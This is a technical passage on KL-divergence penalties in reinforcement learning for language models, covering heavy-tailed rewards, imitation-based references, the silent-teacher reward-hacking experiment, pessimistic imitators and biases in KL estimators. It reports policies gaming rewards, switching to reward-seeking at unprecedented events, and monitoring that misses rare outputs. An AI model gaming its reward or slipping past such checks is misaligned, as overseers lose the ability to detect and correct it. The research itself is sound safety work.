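These results are reassuring about common outputs but less informative about rare ones. The policies in the table rely on responses with reference probabilities of 10^−8 and below, which a sample of 16,000 will almost certainly miss. Describing the tail beyond the sampled range requires extrapolation, usually by estimating a tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a power-law tail.

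*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input appeared to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The estimates also depend on the scale of the scores. Toxicity expressed as a probability seemed to have a very heavy tail, with an index around 1, but the heaviness disappeared when Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check whether its estimates were stable.

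Later work has not found heavy tails to be common. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Stronger selection rarely made answers less accurate, and did so only in code generation. They also proved that no finite set of responses can rule out a decline at larger N. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt, but its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the index measures how scores cluster near the maximum, not the kind of tail in the theorem.

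Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1340 under Llama. Suppose a policy used this output 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama. Its KL would be

0.01 × (1340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

The paper's formula for the gain in mean reward, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190, but the paper prints 0.0257 beside it. That figure would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so either the formula or the printed result probably has a sign error. The gain is tiny in either case, and the paper notes that selecting high-scoring ordinary responses would yield far more reward for the same KL. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a tiny KL produces a large reward.

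The penalty might not deter such an output in every case. At β = 0.001, the penalty for 13.35 nats is only 0.013, which is less than either version of the gain. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so others may score higher.

### Whether training would find such policies

A limit on response length makes the number of possible responses finite, so a language model's reward has a maximum. Strictly, then, the reward cannot be heavy-tailed, and "arbitrarily high" can only mean as high as that maximum. But a maximum gives little protection unless it is low. If rewards span a range R, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits the rise in mean reward to R · √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.00015 nats, that limit is about 0.09 when R is 10 and about 8,700 when R is a million. Mroueh notes that most reward models are built with no limit on their scores.

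Developers can clip the reward at a low maximum. This removes the problem with few drawbacks if extreme scores are mostly errors, but it does harm when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent whose profits were clipped would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Training would first have to sample their rare outputs, and at s = 10^6, a run that draws a million responses from the reference has about a one-in-a-million chance of including any. Training is more likely to reach them gradually, by reinforcing similar outputs with moderately high scores. The reference must produce some of these intermediate outputs for this to happen, and it may be more likely to do so if it learned by imitating people.

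Kwa and colleagues created such a path deliberately. They trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted β to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, it filled its responses with the word, and its proxy reward passed one billion. The experiment confirms that a KL target does not necessarily stop this process, but the flaw was unusually easy to find because the model only had to add the word.

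Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used a less obvious flaw. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty and made the reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. A stronger reward model that was not used in training stood in for the true reward. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Like the bonus for "the", this heavy tail was artificial, and the paper reports that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

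If training started to exploit a heavy tail, developers would have a good chance of noticing. A rare response affects the policy only if its reward is enormous, and such a reward would stand out in the training records. Reading samples of the policy's output would be much less reliable, because at s = 10^6 only one response in 100,000 comes from the boosted tail, and the rest look exactly like the reference's. Checking rewards could also fail if a capable model worked out how its reward was calculated and produced extreme outputs it had never tried in training, though this is much more speculative.

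## When the reference is a model that imitates people

Developers can seldom write down the behaviour they trust, so they train a model to predict what certain trusted people do and use it as the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model can give far less protection than staying close to what those people actually do. Their argument applies to rewards between 0 and 1, so it doesn't depend on heavy-tailed rewards.

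### Close to the model, far from the people

This setting involves three distributions: the people, the model and the policy. Training a model to predict people minimises KL(people‖model), the forward direction, which hardly penalises the model for producing things that people never do. Fine-tuning then limits KL(policy‖model). The designers want KL(policy‖people) to be small, but it can be large even when the other two are small.

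Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose people never choose yes, the model chooses yes with probability 0.005, and the policy is identical to the model. Then KL(policy‖model) is zero and KL(people‖model) is 0.005 nats, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite. The same happens for any smaller positive probability.

Unlike ordinary distances, KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The yes-or-no example mostly shows that KL is asymmetric, since KL(model‖people) is infinite too. But the problem remains when every divergence is finite and the model is close to the people in both directions. In the worked example, suppose people produce B with probability 10^−100, the model with probability 10^−6, and the policy with probability 0.01.

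| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(people‖model) | 0.000001 |
| KL(model‖people) | 0.0002 |
| KL(policy‖model) | 0.082 |
| KL(policy‖people) | 2.25 |

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proves that the discrepancy can be as large as one likes, even with finite values throughout. The reason is visible in an identity that follows from the definition of KL:

KL(policy‖people) = KL(policy‖model) + average of log(model/people) under the policy

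The last term measures how much the model overestimates the probability of the policy's outputs. Training the model on human data corrects its errors mainly on outputs that people produce, but reinforcement learning can move the policy to outputs where those errors are large.

KL does satisfy a weaker inequality, which *Shifted Composition III* (2024) calls the KL weak triangle inequality:

KL(policy‖people) ≤ 2 · KL(policy‖model) + log(average of model/people under the model)

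The last term is the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the example above it is about 203 nats, so the bound is correct but useless. A much better bound holds for Gaussian distributions. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if KL(policy‖model) and KL(model‖people) are both 0.01, then KL(policy‖people) is at most about 0.04. This is somewhat reassuring for simple robot controllers, but human behaviour in general is not Gaussian.

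### Switching at an unprecedented event

These examples show only that a model could overestimate the probability of the wrong outputs. The main theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, must overestimate it. Solomonoff induction is a form of Bayesian prediction that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable model of the data. A model whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so simpler models start with more weight, and models that predict the data well gain weight. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for careful, open-minded reasoning.

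Suppose trusted people chose an agent's first actions, and the predictor learned from those actions and is the reference for the rest. Let E be an event that has never happened before and that a short program can recognise. For example, E might be that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof has five steps.

1. Take any program that models the people. Write a second program that copies the first until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with nearly maximal reward and follows it.
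2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, b. These describe the reward function, the event and a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−b times the first's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every program that models the people. When E happens, the modified programs together have at least 2^−b of the total weight.
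5. The reference therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−b times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The ratio t never exceeds 2^b, and the KL is at most b · log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

The paper prints the bound as b/log 2, which is also true but about twice as large if the logarithm is natural.

The policy incurs this KL divergence only once, and the amount is the same whether it seeks reward for a hundred actions or a million, and however safe the people are. It is also the log(1/q) for a policy that moves entirely onto a set B, where B is now reward-seeking behaviour and q is at least 2^−b. A policy can keep its whole KL allowance for E by copying the reference exactly until then.

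More training data helps very little. As simple events happen, the ones that haven't happened yet take longer to describe, which raises b. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", because some enormous values of T have very short descriptions. The next such step could be far beyond any agent's lifetime, so the practical case depends more on their other example, that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The description of the reward target can also get longer, but only roughly as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

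How much the theorem matters depends on b. A limit of 20 nats is only 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, which is hardly enough to describe a search for high reward. The theorem therefore does not show that such a tight limit would fail. A limit on an agent's whole lifetime would have to be looser. At 0.001 nats per action, the total over a million actions would be 1,000 nats, or more than 1,400 bits.

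Real networks are also not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues reply that a problem with ideally careful reasoning may well appear in machine learning systems as they reason more carefully, and they advise against using a reference that approximates ideal Bayesian imitation. They show that total variation would do worse than KL even with a perfect model of the people being imitated, and they do not attribute the problem to KL itself.

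### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. This base model also wrote the student's lines. A classifier rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the rating was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

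A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to constrain the policy at that point kept it from learning at all. The researchers therefore designed the network to keep each episode's KL within a budget, which they raised gradually during training. Three runs ended with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its reward stayed low.

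With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards add up over an episode, so many empty replies can earn more than a few cheerful ones. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget moving towards silence but could not make the student's replies reliably empty.

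Much of the KL came from the first few replies. Once a transcript contained several silent exchanges, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added little further KL. This matches the one-time KL increase in the theorem.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
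|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The intervals are about as wide as 300 independent comparisons would give. They do not account for differences between training runs, and only three runs remained at each budget. GPT-3.5 is also a weak judge by current standards, but preferring a teacher who speaks to one who doesn't is a simple judgement.

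Cohen and colleagues also retrained the policies with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The share of empty teacher replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally.

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) defines an episode's total KL as the expected sum of the KLs at its individual steps. Dividing this total by the number of tokens hides a one-time switch in the policy's behavior. If the switch adds 15 nats to the total, the average is 0.06 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.0015 over 10,000, although the policy spends more of the longer episode misbehaving. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers monitor the total.

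The theoretical argument's premise that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions remains untested. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. In the theorem, a short program finds high-reward behaviour by searching for it, and that behaviour may be very complicated. The experiment shows only that a policy can redirect an imitative model to a simple habit with little KL divergence. It used a single reference model, so it does not show whether more training data would have increased the KL divergence required.

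It is also uncertain whether the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can show a behaviour in every episode only if the reference shows it in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would include a teacher who repeatedly met a student's remarks with silence. Their doubt is plausible, but they did not measure how often this happens, and the 10-nat policy was not always silent. If a policy is silent in only half its episodes, its KL from people exceeds 10 nats only if people do this less than about once in two billion conversations.

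### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is to keep the KL limit but change the reference to the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The new reference also uses many models of the people, but it gives each action the lowest probability under any plausible model, rather than an average across models.

To find the plausible models, the imitator ranks all models by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. Where the plausible models disagree, the lowest probabilities they give each action add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action.

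Suppose one of the plausible models describes the people exactly. The lowest probability can never be higher than the true one, so

KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖people)

Any limit on the left-hand side therefore also limits the right-hand side, which is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. If people would never take an action, the pessimistic imitator gives it probability zero, and any finite KL limit rules it out. The true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − c/w, where w is its starting weight.

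Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the travel agent's choices. At one point, plausible models gave a particular choice probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. Over 32,768 steps, three-eighths of which involved a request from a client, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or with about 4% of requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

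The proven limit on questions is much weaker. It says that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / c³

where A is the number of possible actions. The chance of asking must therefore fall towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. In the toy problem c was 10^−14, and if all the models started with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10^50.

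The guarantee also requires the set of models to include an exact description of the people, which is unrealistic, and c to be well below w, which nobody knows. When the plausible models disagree completely, every possible action has probability zero, so the policy must be allowed to stop and ask for help. The largest obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build the imitator for a language model, so they did not test it as a reference. A group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important possibility.

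### Later attempts and objections

The closest practical method is for generating outputs, not for fine-tuning. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several language models, some of which may be unsafe. Their algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under every model. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

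The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the safest s models, and the algorithm works without identifying those models. With s = 1, the method relies on the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little that the algorithm will often abstain. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues found that the algorithm does abstain often and becomes highly vulnerable when someone deliberately manipulates the unsafe models.

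*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) removes the KL limit and uses the argument about unprecedented events to make the agent defer to a trusted mentor. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very bad reward of −L. When a simple event happens for the first time, some of the models the agent considers predict −L from then on, and past data cannot rule them out. If L is large enough, the predicted value falls below a threshold and a mentor takes control. If L is at least a constant times 2^b, the agent never causes an event with a b-bit description before a mentor does.

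This agent is not computable either. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it cannot achieve a simply described outcome that its mentors never reach. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might create a successor without the same safeguard, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The reader suggested penalising departures from the reference at several scales, such as in a summary of the conversation as well as in its tokens. But summarising the policy's and the reference's conversations in the same way cannot increase the KL between them, so comparing those summaries would not catch anything the full KL missed. The idea would need a better reference for summaries, perhaps a model trained on summaries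 of real conversations.

Another objection in the discussion was that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Curing malaria might deserve a high reward even if it took steps that no person would think of. Another reader doubted that imitation is a more limited guide than predicted reward, since a situation familiar enough for predicting rewards is probably familiar enough for predicting normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance, and aim for systems that are decently superhuman without being catastrophic.

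A KL limit leaves room for unusual skill built from ordinary actions. Suppose a chess program always plays a move that people would choose a tenth of the time. Over 40 moves, its KL from people is 92 nats. If the reference is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, a limit that large also allows a switch to any behaviour with a 133-bit description, including behaviour that people would never show. The pessimistic imitator would rule that behaviour out. However, the chess program might then need more than 92 nats, because the lowest plausible probability of each move could be below a tenth.

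## Exploding gradients and unreliable estimates of KL

A model that imitates people can give sensible actions almost no probability. If the policy takes those actions, the KL penalty becomes very large and keeps the policy close to guesses that the reference has no evidence for. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) reports this problem in simulated robots.

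### References that are too certain

Rudner and colleagues start from demonstrations, which record the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took. They train a neural network to output a Gaussian distribution over actions for each state, maximising the probability of the expert's actions. The network then serves as the reference for a second policy, which learns by trial and error.

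The demonstrations constrain the network's variance only in states that the expert visited. The variance should be large in other states, because the network has no evidence about what the expert would do there, but in practice it collapses. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small along the expert's trajectories and fell to nearly zero away from them.

For Gaussian policies with a one-dimensional action, the KL has an exact formula:

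KL(policy‖ref) = log(σ_ref/σ) + (σ² + d²)/(2σ_ref²) − ½

Here σ and σ_ref are the standard deviations of the policy and the reference, and d is the gap between their means. The KL increases with d at a rate of d/σ_ref². The table shows the KL and this rate for d = 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

| Reference variance | Reference standard deviation | KL in nats | Rate of increase with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
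| 0.005 | 0.071 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 128 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

A Gaussian policy with the wrong mean takes nearly all its actions where the reference has little density, whereas the policy in the worked example uses B for only 1% of its outputs. The KL average therefore gives these actions' log-ratios nearly full weight, and the log-ratios grow with the square of the distance from the reference mean.

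Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient used in training contains the term (action − reference mean)/σ_ref², multiplied by β. For an action at a fixed distance from the reference mean, this term grows in proportion to 1/σ_ref² as the reference variance σ_ref² shrinks, so an overconfident reference has much the same effect as a larger β. If the reward rises by 1 per unit of action and β = 0.1, the best policy is the reference shifted by σ_ref²/β, which is 0.1 when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.001 when it is 0.01.

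To isolate the effect of variance, they kept the reference policy's mean the same throughout, using one that achieves 60% of the best performance on simulated walking and running tasks. They then set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance shrank, the KL and the gradients grew sharply, and training became unstable or reached lower returns. At even smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

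In the door task, all the references compared had the same mean, which opens the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in their variance. When the variance came from a neural network, an ensemble of networks or a network with random dropout, the trained policy succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, but when it came from a Gaussian process, success reached nearly 100%. A Gaussian process predicts an action from the demonstrations in similar states, and its variance grows as the state becomes less like any of them.

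The neural references already had a variance floor of about 0.01, but it did not fix the problem. The floor keeps the KL from overflowing but cannot make the variance larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. A gap of 0.5 from the reference's mean still produces a KL of 12.5 nats, even where that mean is a guess.

Rudner and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the policy towards these bad guesses. This doesn't seem to fully explain the door result, because a policy that copied the shared mean should have succeeded about 80% of the time. Unstable training probably accounts for much of the difference. In the walking and running tasks, Rudner and colleagues found that gradients also exploded in the network that predicts future reward, and the policy relies on those predictions to improve.

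Other remedies only partly worked. Rewarding the reference for randomness raised its variance, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them. Penalising large network weights did not fix this either. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its gradient grows as 1/σ_ref instead of 1/σ_ref². On a walking task, the policy with a Laplace reference slightly outperformed one trained without demonstrations, but it learned nothing useful on the door task.

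The Gaussian process is slower, but practical for small datasets. With 15,000 data points, each round of training on a running task took 47 seconds instead of 12. It can also work with very little data. On that task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen.

A wide reference lets the policy explore states where the expert gave no guidance. That suits the door task, where the reward is correct because the door either opens or stays shut. If the reward were flawed, a wide reference would weaken the penalty in unfamiliar states, where the reward is least trustworthy. The pessimistic imitator described earlier instead strengthens the penalty in those states.

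### When a sample misses the rare outputs

Even with a good reference, a program usually has to estimate the KL by averaging log t over responses drawn from the policy. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would equal the true KL. But *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it has high variance and can be negative, which the true KL never is.

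In the worked example, the policy gives B a probability of 0.01, so a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including no member of B. Every response in such a sample has a log t of about −0.01, so the KL estimate is also about −0.01, although the true KL is 0.082. If the sample includes exactly one member of B, the estimate is almost exactly right, and if it includes two, the estimate is 0.174. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the KL takes about 12,500 responses. In the variant, a sample that misses B gives the same estimate of −0.01, while the true KL is 2.25.

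These errors harm the training signal less than one might expect. When the program subtracts β log t from each reward, each sampled member of B loses 9.2β, regardless of how many others are in the batch. If the batch contains no members of B, B receives neither reward nor penalty.

The errors matter more when developers use the total KL to judge how far the policy has moved, or when a program adjusts β to hold the KL at a target. A batch that misses B makes the KL look too low, so the program may lower β just as B becomes more common. Policies that exploit a heavy-tailed reward are even harder to detect from sampled KL estimates, because their extreme outputs can be far rarer than B.

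### The k1, k2 and k3 estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are now standard. The first, k1, is the log-ratio, log t. The second, k2, is half its square, which is never negative but is biased. The third, k3, adds 1/t − 1 to the log-ratio. This extra term averages zero under the policy as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can, because 1/t then averages 1. It also tends to cancel some of the noise in log t, and k3 is never negative.

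| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | log t | ½(log t)² | log t + 1/t − 1 |
| Value in B, main case | 9.21 | 42.4 | 8.21 |
| Value outside B | −0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Average, main case (true KL 0.082) | 0.082 | 0.42 | 0.082 |
| Average, variant (true KL 2.25) | 2.25 | 255 | 2.25 |

Schulman tested the estimators on two Gaussians with the same width and slightly different means, where the true KL was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times. k2's average was off by 0.2% in this test and by 25% when the KL was 0.5. At the larger KL, k3 remained unbiased and was slightly less noisy than the others. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

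That advantage nearly disappears in the worked example. The standard deviation of a single k3 value is 0.82, compared with 0.92 for k1, because almost all the variation comes from whether the response is in B. k3 also makes the problem harder to notice. When a sample misses B, k1 gives a negative number, which is impossible for a KL divergence and might alert a developer. k3 gives 0.00005, which is about 1,600 times too small but looks plausible for a policy that has hardly moved.

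k3 can also do much worse than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 0.2 and compared it with a reference of standard deviation 1. The true KL was 1.134. Over four runs, k1's averages were all within 1% of this, while k3's ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The policy was so narrow that it almost never sampled the outputs where 1/t is huge, and k3's average depends on them. In this example its variance is infinite.

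If the policy never produces some of the reference's outputs, k3 is biased as well. Its average is lower than the KL by the total probability that the reference gives those outputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a policy that is uniform from 0 to 1 and a reference that is uniform from 0 to 2. The KL is 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19.

### Computing more of the KL exactly

A program can reduce the noise by replacing some of the sampling with exact sums. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator that does this. For a language model, the natural version samples a response but computes the KL over the entire vocabulary at each token. If the first token determines whether a response belongs to B, this sum includes B's full contribution every time, even when the sampled response is outside B. If the policy differs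 from the reference only after a rare opening passage, the program still has to sample that passage to measure the difference.

Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so some programs keep only the K most probable tokens and merge the rest into a single category. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that the KL computed this way is too low by exactly the probability of the merged category times the KL within it. Zhang's KL is between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained, but the identity also holds for KL(policy‖ref).

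The error can be large when B is rare under both policies. Suppose B is a single token, and the merged category has 5% of the policy's probability, including the 1% on B. The merged calculation then gives a KL of 0.0011 instead of 0.082, because it includes the small rise in the category's total probability but not the ten-thousandfold rise in B's.

Clipping negative estimates to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Zhang points out, it makes the estimator biased. In the worked example, clipping each response's k1 at zero raises the average from 0.082 to 0.092.

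### Why a good estimate can give a bad gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, its rate of change with respect to the network's parameters. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an accurate estimate of the KL does not guarantee an accurate gradient.

The policy affects the KL both by determining which responses are sampled and through its probabilities inside log t. Automatic differentiation, which training programs use to compute gradients, normally treats the sampled responses as fixed, so differentiating a sample average of k1 captures only the effect through log t. Since the reference is fixed, the gradient of log t is the gradient of log policy(y). This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own responses because their probabilities always add up to one, so the k1 term adds noise but no penalty.

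The correct gradient is the average of log t times the gradient of log policy(y). The other estimators differ only in the coefficient that replaces log t. During training, a larger coefficient lowers the probability of a response more strongly.

| Method | Coefficient | In B, main case | In B, variant | Outside B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract k1 from the reward | log t | 9.2 | 226 | −0.010 |
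| Differentiate k2 | log t | 9.2 | 226 | −0.010 |
| Differentiate k3 | 1 − 1/t | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.010 |
| Differentiate k1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

k2 has the wrong value and the right gradient, while k3 has the right value and the wrong gradient. Subtracting k1 from the reward also works, because the program then treats log t as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of log policy(y), as it does with any reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reach the same conclusions about k1.

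Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(ref‖policy), so GRPO may have come to penalise forward KL by accident. All of that gradient comes from the extra term 1/t − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that multiplying this term by any number λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the penalty's gradient by λ.

k3 therefore has the same weakness as forward KL for outputs that are rare under the reference. A reward advantage of about 1.0β is enough for B to hold a 1% share, however small q is.

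k3 has the opposite problem with outputs that the policy has made much rarer than the reference does. At t = 0.001, the correct coefficient is −6.9 and k3's is −999. The policy seldom samples such outputs, so training occasionally receives a huge update. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of k3's coefficient is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy.

### Tests of the gradients

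Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on a small problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the exact answer. Differentiating k1 made the KL rise, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Differentiating k3 brought the policy closer to the reference, though more slowly than the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 converged to the optimum for a forward KL penalty instead of the optimum for the intended penalty.

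Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 gave similar rewards at each level of KL. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. Schulman explains more generally that the standard f-divergences have almost the same shape when two distributions are close.

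But a low KL does not imply that every ratio is close to 1. In the main case, the reverse KL is only 0.082 nats, but the coefficients for B differ by a factor of nine. With q = 10^−10 instead, the reverse KL would be only 0.17 nats, but the factor would be 18. The two methods can therefore have similar average results and still treat rare outputs differently.

The methods differed clearly in a second experiment, where Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL. The correct gradient for each token reduced the KL steadily, while k3 made little progress. Because this test had no reward, it shows how the gradients behave far from a reference but not how they affect reward hacking.

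Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using β = 0.5. Training with k1 as the loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty, although the larger model eventually drifted further from the reference. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, but gave slightly lower scores. On mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6% with k2, 31.4% with k3 and 41.4% with no penalty. A penalty this strong should prevent some improvement if it works as intended, so these scores aren't evidence against k2's gradient.

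### Long responses and old samples

Many programs compute a KL loss for each token and add up the losses. Even with the right coefficient for each token, this omits part of the gradient, because earlier tokens affect the KL of later ones. Tang and Munos found that including these effects reduced the KL faster in the imitation experiment.

The omission matters when a common token leads to a rare response. If B is the six-token pattern described earlier, the reference uses its first token 10% of the time and the policy uses it 10.9%. In a response from B, the per-token loss gives the first token a coefficient of 0.09, while the full gradient gives it 9.2 by including the log-ratios of the tokens that follow. The per-token loss therefore discourages the policy from completing the pattern but hardly discourages it from starting one.

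Programs often save time by reusing samples from an earlier version of the policy, which is another source of error. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy whose KL it measures. For other tokens, the estimate is still non-negative, but its average no longer equals KL in either direction.

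KL estimates computed from old samples can be far too low when the current policy has learned a new behaviour. Suppose the earlier policy produced B once in 10,000 responses and the current one produces it once in 100. Averaging k3 over the old samples gives about 0.0009, roughly a hundredth of the true KL. In their study of policy-gradient algorithms, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's penalty has this flaw because it omits the importance weight, which is the current policy's probability of each token divided by the old policy's.

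Even k2's gradient is biased on old samples, though *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes its bias as generally smaller than that of k1 or k3. The paper uses k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient. Differentiating k1 on old samples is harmful because it lowers the probability of whatever the old policy produced. This may help explain why, in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), training with k1 drove the estimated KL below zero and the gradients exploded, while only k2 trained stably.

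Importance weights correct the average, but they do not make rare outputs appear more often. In the example above, each old response from B would get a weight of 100, and a batch of 100 old responses would still contain no response from B 99% of the time.

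## Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

Reverse KL charges little for rare outputs because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio t. The chi-squared divergence averages (t − 1)² over the reference, so it grows with the ratio itself. In the worked example, where the policy gives the set B a share α and the reference gives it q,

chi-squared = (α − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≈ α²/q

The chi-squared divergence is about 100 when q = 10^−6 and about 10^96 when q = 10^−100, while the KL divergence is 0.082 and 2.25, respectively. The two also rank policies differently. A policy that drops half of what the reference produces and doubles the probability of the rest has a chi-squared divergence of 1, a hundredth of the value in the main case (q = 10^−6), but its KL is more than eight times larger.

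In the earlier table, raising B to a 1% share takes a reward advantage of about 20,000β under chi-squared and 9.2β under KL. The two values of β aren't directly comparable, since a developer could choose a smaller one for chi-squared. The more important difference is that the required advantage grows in proportion to B's rarity under chi-squared but only logarithmically under KL.

### How chi-squared limits reward errors

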